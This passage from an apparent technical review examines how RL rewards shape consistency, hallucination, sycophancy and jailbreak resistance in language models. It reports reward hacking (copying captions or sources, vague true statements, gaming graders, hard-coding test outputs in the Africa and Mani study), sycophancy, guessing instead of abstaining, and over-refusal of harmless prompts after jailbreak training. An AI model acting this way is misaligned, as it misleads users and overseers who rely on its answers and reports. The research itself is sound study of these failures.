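Removing the penalty accounts for about half of the 24.5-point improvement in consistency and 4.6 of the 6.7 points of accuracy gained on unfamiliar tasks, so part of the inconsistency under ordinary GRPO came from the penalty rather than the answer-only reward. The most consistent model was not the most accurate. It was trained with a bonus that depended on whether a fresh answer from the reference model was correct, and Chen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling.

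CLARITY uses a separate general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters to check whether the reasoning matches the final answer. This model reads the question and the reasoning, then lists the options that the reasoning accepts. If the list is unclear or differs from the final answer, the rollout loses 1 point. A correct answer with contradictory reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer with consistent reasoning. The model doesn't need legal or medical expertise, because it only has to recognise statements such as "option A is correct".

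The full CLARITY method reached 94.1% consistency in law and 89.5% in medicine. Across the two subjects, an average of 58.9% of responses were both correct and consistent, compared with 51.4% for answer-only training. The paper's abstract calls this a 7.5% improvement in final accuracy, but accuracy alone rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%. CLARITY also recombines easy questions into harder ones. Without that step, average accuracy was 59.3%, so the consistency training lowered accuracy by 1.8 points compared with answer-only training. Both versions of CLARITY were still far more accurate than the untrained model (39.4%) and slightly more consistent, so neither involved a trade-off by the definition used earlier.

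The judge has to catch contradictions reliably for training to discourage them. The 7-billion-parameter judge caught 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found, while a 1.5-billion-parameter judge caught 40% and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge made the model's reasoning simpler and more superficial. Replacing the judge with fixed text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4% and made responses shorter.

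Even the 7-billion-parameter judge encouraged shallow reasoning unless Lin and colleagues first used 500 examples to train the model to discuss the options one at a time. Without this training, responses became much shorter and increasingly avoided discussing individual options, which left the judge less to check. With this training, legal and medical experts rated the final model slightly higher for correctness than the model rewarded only for its final answers (3.5 versus 3.3 out of 5, in a sample of 50 responses).

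### When a consistency reward favors easy strategies

Zhao and colleagues tried the simplest combined reward, which gives credit for a correct answer only if a judge finds the reasoning consistent with it. This kept accuracy and consistency from diverging during training. On ordinary questions, it also generally increased the share of responses that were both correct and consistent.

Problems arose when the training was also meant to make the model resist misleading text. In these runs, counting and spatial questions appeared 40% of the time with an added caption or opening line of reasoning, which was equally likely to be true or false. With answer-only rewards, this training made the model much better at ignoring false captions, though consistency still declined. With the combined reward, training became unstable and the model fell back on copying the supplied text.

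One test image showed carrot sticks, but its caption called them celery sticks. The model trained with the combined reward repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained with answer-only rewards described the image independently of the caption and answered correctly.

Copying the added text is perfectly consistent and earns full reward whenever that text is true. To do better, a model has to look at the image and decide whether to trust the text, which is harder to learn. The researchers conclude that the starting model could not reliably distinguish valid cues from invalid ones. Tying the consistency reward to correctness avoids rewarding wrong answers, but it can still favor an easy strategy over careful reasoning.

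### Why agreement does not show that the reasoning caused the answer

An argument that agrees perfectly with the answer may still be unfaithful, since the model may settle on its answer before it writes the argument. A consistency reward can encourage this, because the model can remove a contradiction by changing its argument to fit the answer.

To find out whether an answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what happens. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut it short at each of its $T$ tokens. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first $k$ tokens, their measure of causal importance is

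$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, the score is 0. If it stays at 0.25 for the first half of the reasoning and is 0.95 from then on, the score is about 0.15 with natural logarithms.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to stand alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then ask another model to solve the problem from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same result.

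When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with answer-only rewards on 40 text-based reasoning tasks, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was largely determined before it wrote the reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The reasoning seems to have been unnecessary on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15. Models trained to answer these tasks directly did about as well as those trained with reasoning, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

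Yu and colleagues improved both causal importance and sufficiency in two ways. On eight tasks where the scores had been near zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 with 64 of these examples and about 0.05 without them, and accuracy was also higher with the examples. They also tried adding either measure to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the answer-only reward.

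The gains from rewarding sufficiency remained when paraphrases of the question were removed from the reasoning, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to repeat the question. A high causal score shows that the answer depends on having the reasoning text, but the text could still misdescribe or leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

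## How correctness rewards affect hallucination, and what factual rewards change

Rewarding only the final answer can also make a model state more falsehoods, because such rewards usually give nothing for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing pays even if $p$ is 0.01. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, answering earns

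$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. In general, if correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn $r_+$, $r_0$ and $r_-$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{r_0 - r_-}{r_+ - r_-}.$$

By choosing these three numbers, a developer decides how confident the model should be before it answers.

Suppose that one of four GRPO rollouts is correct, one abstains and two are wrong. If the correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the abstention has an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the advantages are 1.51 for the correct answer, 0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer, so training reinforces the abstention, though less than the correct answer. Under this second scheme, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong rollouts outnumber correct ones.

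### When rewarding correct answers increases hallucination

On short factual questions, every response is correct, wrong or an abstention. The hallucination rate therefore rises if training removes more abstentions than it adds correct answers, and falls if it removes fewer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report both outcomes in *TruthRL*. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. After normalisation, this is the same as giving 1 and 0. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks before and after training. The abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the rates of correct and wrong answers from 100%.

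| Model | Documents supplied | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 32.1% → 36.7% | 14.8% → 0.0% | 53.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 22.7% → 28.6% | 15.9% → 0.8% | 61.4% → 70.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 37.7% → 52.2% | 8.2% → 0.1% | 54.1% → 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | 38.6% → 47.9% | 14.9% → 2.0% | 46.5% → 50.1% |

Abstention almost disappeared in all four cases. Without documents, accuracy rose by only 5 or 6 points, so most of the lost abstentions became wrong answers. With documents, the same reward reduced hallucination in Llama but increased it in Qwen. Llama's accuracy rose by 14.5 points, while its abstention rate fell by 8.1 points. Qwen had abstained more often before training, and its 9.3-point gain in accuracy was smaller than its drop in abstention.

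### The hallucination tax

Guessing does the most harm when a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 math problems. Correct answers earned 1, while errors and refusals both earned 0, even though every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know.

They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In the original version of one question, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting with 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the remaining numbers. The researchers removed the statement that the list starts with 1, so the problem no longer had a unique answer, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

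Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax".

They reduced it by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. In the table, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems. Accuracy is averaged over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

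| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Three models learned to refuse but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set. Accuracy fell further with larger shares, dropping by about 10 points at 50% for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. Some of this loss may come from faulty labels, since a manual check found that only 87% of o3-mini's rewritten problems were suitable.

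This reward encourages a model to notice that a question is unanswerable, but not to admit that it can't solve an answerable one. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem has no answer, and $c$ the model's chance of being right if it does have one. Refusing earns $u$ and answering earns $(1-u)c$, so refusing pays when

$$u > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the model is sure that an answer exists, $u$ is 0 and guessing still pays.

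The refusal rates on factual questions don't show whether a model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones, because all the factual test questions were unanswerable (one asks where all aliens are located) and all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary chat models with six reasoning counterparts, which had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning or had learned from long examples of reasoning. They report much higher hallucination rates for the reasoning models on three benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, 45.2%. On HaluEval, where a model picks the true answer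 from two candidates, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 51.8%.

This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it seems. Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with it, while the other four learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Guessing between two answers should give about 50% on HaluEval, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.6%, which suggests that many of its responses failed for some other reason, such as being incomplete. The paper also includes a counterexample outside the six pairs. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, by 2.9 to 7.6 points, although the two models may differ in other ways.

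Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval responses in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, a kind of inconsistency that answer-only rewards can produce.

They propose three causes for the higher hallucination rates. The first is noisy gradients. If a model is right with probability $p$ and only correct answers earn a reward, the gradient estimate from one response is some vector $g$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Its variance is

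$$p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

When $p$ is small, the gradient variance that the paper describes as extremely high is so only relative to the square of the average gradient. The ratio of the two is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 when $p$ is 0.01.

The second proposed cause is that a model has to keep its output fairly random to find correct answers, and more random output contains more false claims. But the paper assumes this need for exploration, and nothing in the reward itself keeps the output random. The third proposed cause is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns no reward, so it gets no gradient and cannot improve.

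Noisy or missing gradients can explain why training fails to remove errors, but not why it would add new ones. The incentive to guess explains the new errors more directly, at least when the model was free to abstain.

### Evidence from complete training pipelines

Commercial models go through many training stages, and later stages can counteract the incentive to guess. Wei and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on their four benchmarks. On average, o3 gave wrong answers to 32.7% of questions and GPT-5 to 28.3%. GPT-5 hallucinated less because it abstained more often, on 6.6% of questions compared with 0.6% for o3. Its accuracy was slightly lower (65.1%, compared with 66.7% for o3).

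In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a family of insurance models called INS-S1. They combined rewards for correct answers with rewards for staying faithful to source documents. The hallucination rate was 0.6% on HHEM, a benchmark that checks text against a source.

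General ability did not decline much. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 80.1 on general benchmarks, compared with 79.2 for the model it started from, although its score on Codeforces programming problems fell from 80.9 to 77.6. The low hallucination rate can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the earlier supervised stage included examples of refusing when evidence was missing. Still, the result shows that a pipeline with correctness rewards can produce a model that rarely departs from its sources.

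### Checking each reasoning step

Li and Ng's own remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which adds a factual check on every sentence of the reasoning. A separate model compares sentence $z_j$ with passages from Wikipedia and gives it a score $f_j$ of 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j,$$

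where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. FSPO then adjusts the response's advantage $A$ for each sentence:

$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the evidence supports the sentence,} \\ -|A| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it,} \\ A & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

FSPO avoids GRPO's problem of treating every part of a response alike. When the evidence covers a sentence, FSPO reverses the sign of that sentence's advantage if the sentence is true but the answer that follows is wrong, or if the sentence is false but the answer is right.

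Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, and used the factual checks only on the factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
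| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced some of this improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, however, FSPO outperformed both GRPO with only the answer reward and GRPO with the combined reward but no change of sign, so adjusting individual sentences seems to matter.

FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so the model had not simply learned to say less. Mathematics accuracy was similar with 1,000 to 4,000 factual training questions but lower with 8,000, and HaluEval scores did not improve beyond 2,000.

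### A separate reward for abstaining

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. After training with this reward, the same two models gave these results.

| Model | Documents supplied | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
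|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

Hallucination rates fell by more than half in every case. Compared with the untrained models, accuracy rose only for Llama with documents and fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases. Compared with the correctness reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is.

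Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining when training Llama with documents, and tested it on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model's behavior changed in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it again, to 0.5, removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 of correct ones. The paper concludes that 0 is best, but its main measure is accuracy minus hallucination, which is the average of the 1, 0, −1 reward. A hospital might reasonably prefer 0.5, which gave the fewest wrong answers.

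The method depends heavily on the grader. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language model as grader, the trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong, almost none right, and abstained on the rest. This is probably because fixed rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 80% of the time but the rules accept only half of its correct answers, its answers are marked correct only 40% of the time, and abstaining earns more reward.

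Adding a reward for good reasoning raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered accuracy minus hallucination from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining the rewards lowered both scores.

### All-or-nothing factual rewards

Longer answers contain many claims, so a grader can score either the share that is true or the response as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, chose the second option. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) retrieves documents related to the response and asks another model whether they contradict it:

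$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the grader finds no contradiction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule favors leaving out doubtful claims. A response with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, earns the reward about 35% of the time, compared with about 59% for a response with five such claims. Dropping a claim that is 50% likely to be true doubles the chance of earning the reward, while dropping one that is 99% likely to be true hardly changes it.

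Training Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Across two tests of long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. GRPO with VeriScore, which rewards the share of supported claims, reduced it to 40.6%. However, the VeriScore model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for Binary RAR. The VeriScore model had learned to write vague statements that were trivially true.

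Binary RAR may have done well on general benchmarks partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training early if its score on any of them dropped by more than 10%.

On short questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. The threshold for answering is then 100%, so abstaining always scores at least as well as answering. Only the KL penalty stops the model from abstaining on everything. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, Qwen3-8B ended up abstaining 55.2% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When told to make its best guess, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

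If the KL penalty is too weak, the model can earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers. This happened in one comparison with a coefficient of 0.001, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented it. Changing the reward led the model to exploit it in other ways. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When the reward was a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned the grader's preferred style.

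*MARCH* uses an all-or-nothing reward without a separate grader. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, give one model three roles. As the "Solver", it answers a question from retrieved documents. As the "Proposer", it turns the claims in that answer, mainly those involving numbers, into questions $q_i$ with answers $a_i$. As the "Checker", it answers the same questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's response, and a majority vote over several attempts gives $\hat{a}_i$. The reward is

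$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}_i \text{ for every } i, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hiding the response from the Checker matters because a checker that sees a plausible claim tends to accept it. The reward still measures agreement between two outputs of one model, so it can't detect a misreading that the Solver and the Checker share. But the Checker works from the documents, which makes this reward less risky than a majority vote among unsupported answers.

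On four tests of faithfulness to documents, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 55.2% to about 75%. A response with no checkable claims would also earn the maximum reward, but the model still gave substantive answers. Its accuracy on questions that require combining several documents rose from 19.3% to 37.8% when Li and colleagues trained it on general questions. These results may be slightly inflated, because they chose the checkpoint with the best average on the evaluation benchmarks.

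In MARCH, penalizing the share of wrong claims gave an average of 55.5% over seven scores, compared with 61.3% for the all-or-nothing rule. In another comparison, rewards of −1 and 0 gave 59.1%, while rewards of 0 and 1 gave 50.4%. These two schemes differ only by adding 1 to every reward, which doesn't change which responses are better, and GRPO would cancel the difference. MARCH uses PPO, which learns to predict rewards during training, so the gap probably reflects how that learning started, although the paper attributes it to a stronger corrective signal.

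### Rewarding coverage as well as precision

A model can always satisfy a reward for precision by saying less, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu added a reward for completeness. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes their method, KLCF. "Consistency" here means agreement between the trained model's output and the knowledge already in the original model, not logical consistency.

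Before training, they collect claims that the original model makes in answer to each question and keep those that Wikipedia supports. This gives a checklist of facts that the model should be able to state. A grader marks each item as consistent with a new response, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $n_c$, $n_x$ and $n_m$ for the three counts, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x + n_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x}.$$

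A third reward, $R_{\text{truth}}$, covers claims that are not on the checklist. It is the average probability, as estimated by a model trained on verified claims, that each claim in the response is true. The factual reward is the weighted sum

$$R_{\text{fact}} = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \lambda R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}},$$

to which the researchers add a score for general quality, with a weight of 0.1, and penalties of up to 1 point each for the wrong format and for excessive length.

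They trained Qwen2.5-14B with several sets of weights. In the table, recall and precision come from LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. The win rate comes from LongFact, another test of long answers, and is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| $\kappa,\ \lambda,\ \mu$ | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
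| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

With the checklist alone, the model covered slightly more facts but also made slightly more false claims. With the truth reward alone, precision rose by 29 points and recall fell by the same amount. The mixed weights in the third row improved both precision and recall over the starting model. Most of the recall loss appeared only when $\kappa$ was zero, so even a modest reward for coverage kept the model from saying too little. The loss also depended on the test, since recall on LongFact did not fall even with the truth reward alone.

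### Copying from the source

A model can satisfy a reward for agreeing with a document by copying from it. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a form of reward hacking in their insurance models. A passage copied from a policy is faithful to the policy but may not answer the customer's question.

They revised the reward so that the grader, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, penalizes mechanical copying when it judges faithfulness and also scores how concise and natural the response is. They also added real customer conversations to the training data. The revised reward has more components to weigh against one another. A strong reward for natural expression, for example, could encourage paraphrases that omit a condition in the policy.

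### The unknown effect on logical consistency

None of these studies reports a score for logical consistency among its main results, so the effect on logical consistency is unknown for the correctness reward with unanswerable problems, for FSPO, TruthRL, Binary RAR, KLCF and MARCH, and for the insurance models. *MARCH* does report a "consistency rate", but this is the share of responses that agree with the documents.

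There is some reason to expect factual rewards to improve consistency within a single response. If a response asserts both a claim and its negation, one of them must be false, so a perfect all-or-nothing grader would withhold the reward. A real grader can do this only if the documents cover the claim or it detects the contradiction without them.

All of these methods grade each response by itself, so they discourage a contradiction between separate answers only if the grader can tell which answer is wrong.

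Abstaining makes the effect harder to predict. Suppose a model is 60% likely to answer a factual question correctly in one wording and 40% likely in another. Under TruthRL's reward, it should answer the first version and abstain on the second. The two replies don't contradict each other, but a user who asks both versions would get an answer to only one.

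## How consistency training affects sycophancy, refusals and safety

A model's answer can also change because of text in the prompt that should make no difference. For example, a sycophantic model may agree with a user who mentions believing a wrong answer. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions may comply when the request is part of a role-play, which is one kind of jailbreak. In both cases, developers can use the model's reply to the plain prompt to train it to behave the same way when the extra text is present. This consistency training needs no answer key, but it copies the model's existing behavior, whether good or bad.

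### Ignoring the user's opinion

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of this idea on ordinary Gemma and Gemini models, without reinforcement learning. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. Supervised training then makes that answer more likely in response to a wrapped prompt, which adds a remark such as "I like answer A". Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts, over the closing text they share.

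In the test, a user suggested a wrong option for questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. "Resistance" in the table is the share of questions on which the model did not pick that option. Accuracy was measured on the same exam without suggestions.

| Model | Resistance: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
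| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Sycophancy fell in every case, and most models lost no accuracy. The clearest accuracy losses were in the smallest Gemma model and Gemini, both trained with ACT.

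Even a model unaffected by the suggestion would sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the plain questions wrong. If those errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time, so its resistance could reach about 87%. Irpan and colleagues reached 86% by overwriting the model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. Training reached only 62–64%, so the user's opinion still influenced many answers.

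If the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, BCT trains it to give the same wrong answer whatever the user believes.

The results also depend on whose answers the model learns from. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and its resistance from 86.0% to 81.4%, when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

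For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, so every training target was a refusal. The table shows results before and after BCT. ClearHarm contains harmful requests, while the XSTest and WildJailbreak prompts used here look harmful but are harmless.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | Harmless prompts the model answers, XSTest | Harmless prompts the model answers, WildJailbreak |
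|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 69.8% → 67.4% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 74.4% → 72.1% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 89.5% → 86.0% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 89.5% → 77.9% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

This was a trade-off for Gemini, which went from refusing about 2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts to more than a quarter. The Gemma models' answer rates on harmless prompts fell much less. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so a drop of two or three points is two or three prompts. ACT had a smaller effect on both jailbreaks and refusals. It reduced Gemini's jailbreak success rate only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

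The extra refusals are probably a side effect of training only on refusals. Developers normally add examples in which the model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding them here would fix the problem, but they did not try it. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

They chose training examples in which the model behaved well on the clean prompt because, they warn, the same method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

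### Consistency training on deliberately faulty models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when the starting behavior is bad. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of them to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking. The models learned to game tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs of a program.
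- Emergent misalignment. The models learned to give risky financial advice, and some then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Sycophancy. The training data was about 20 exchanges in which a user proposes a greatest common divisor and the model confirms it. The user was right every time, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.
- Spurious correlation. The models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentions "ambiance".

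Each faulty model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. All seven were supervised, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | the most probable of three answers it sampled |
| Diverse decoding | the answer that a separate model ranks highest, out of three from different sampling procedures |
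| Multi-view consistency | answers that match its own step-by-step or JSON answer in meaning |
| Self-refinement | its own revised draft |
| Self-rewarding | one answer, with its own score attached |
| BCT | its next-word probabilities on a clean prompt |
| ACT | its activations on a clean prompt |

The next table shows how each fault changed. The average changes are in percentage points, and those in the fourth column cover the first five methods on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

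| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Average change, first five methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

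(The text of the paper counts 602 runs, but these totals add up to 682. The tables include 160 runs of ACT and BCT, and the text counts 80.)

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, but sycophancy mostly did not, and spurious correlation rose in some cases and fell in others. I would not conclude much more than that from the individual numbers.

The large falls under ACT and BCT may have occurred because models that can barely answer questions are also unable to game a test. After this training, the models scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. These scores are doubtful, however, because the paper's averages for the other five methods don't match. The same 482 runs on the smaller models average about 52% when grouped by method and 33% when grouped by model.

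The count of runs is also less informative than it looks, because it records only whether a fault became less common. Runs with no change are grouped with runs where the fault became more common.

The average rise in sycophancy under the first five methods came mostly from one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise across all five smaller models was 4.2 points, so sycophancy in the other three must have risen by only about half a point on average. Africa and Mani read the Llama comparison as evidence that instruction tuning protects against this effect, and they advise developers to deal with sycophancy before any consistency training.

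The effects of consistency training can reverse with model size. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each combination had only one run, and Africa and Mani call the results exploratory.

They also tested the models on StrongREJECT, which scores how far a model complies with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix treats this as an improvement, but a higher score means the model is less safe.

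### Whether choosing the best-scoring answer explains the changes

Several of these methods sample a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a result about when this makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{\max}$ be the highest of $k$ independent scores, each with cumulative distribution $F$. Then

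$$P(\text{the chosen answer is faulty}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big], \qquad P(S_{\max} \le t) = F(t)^k \le F(t).$$

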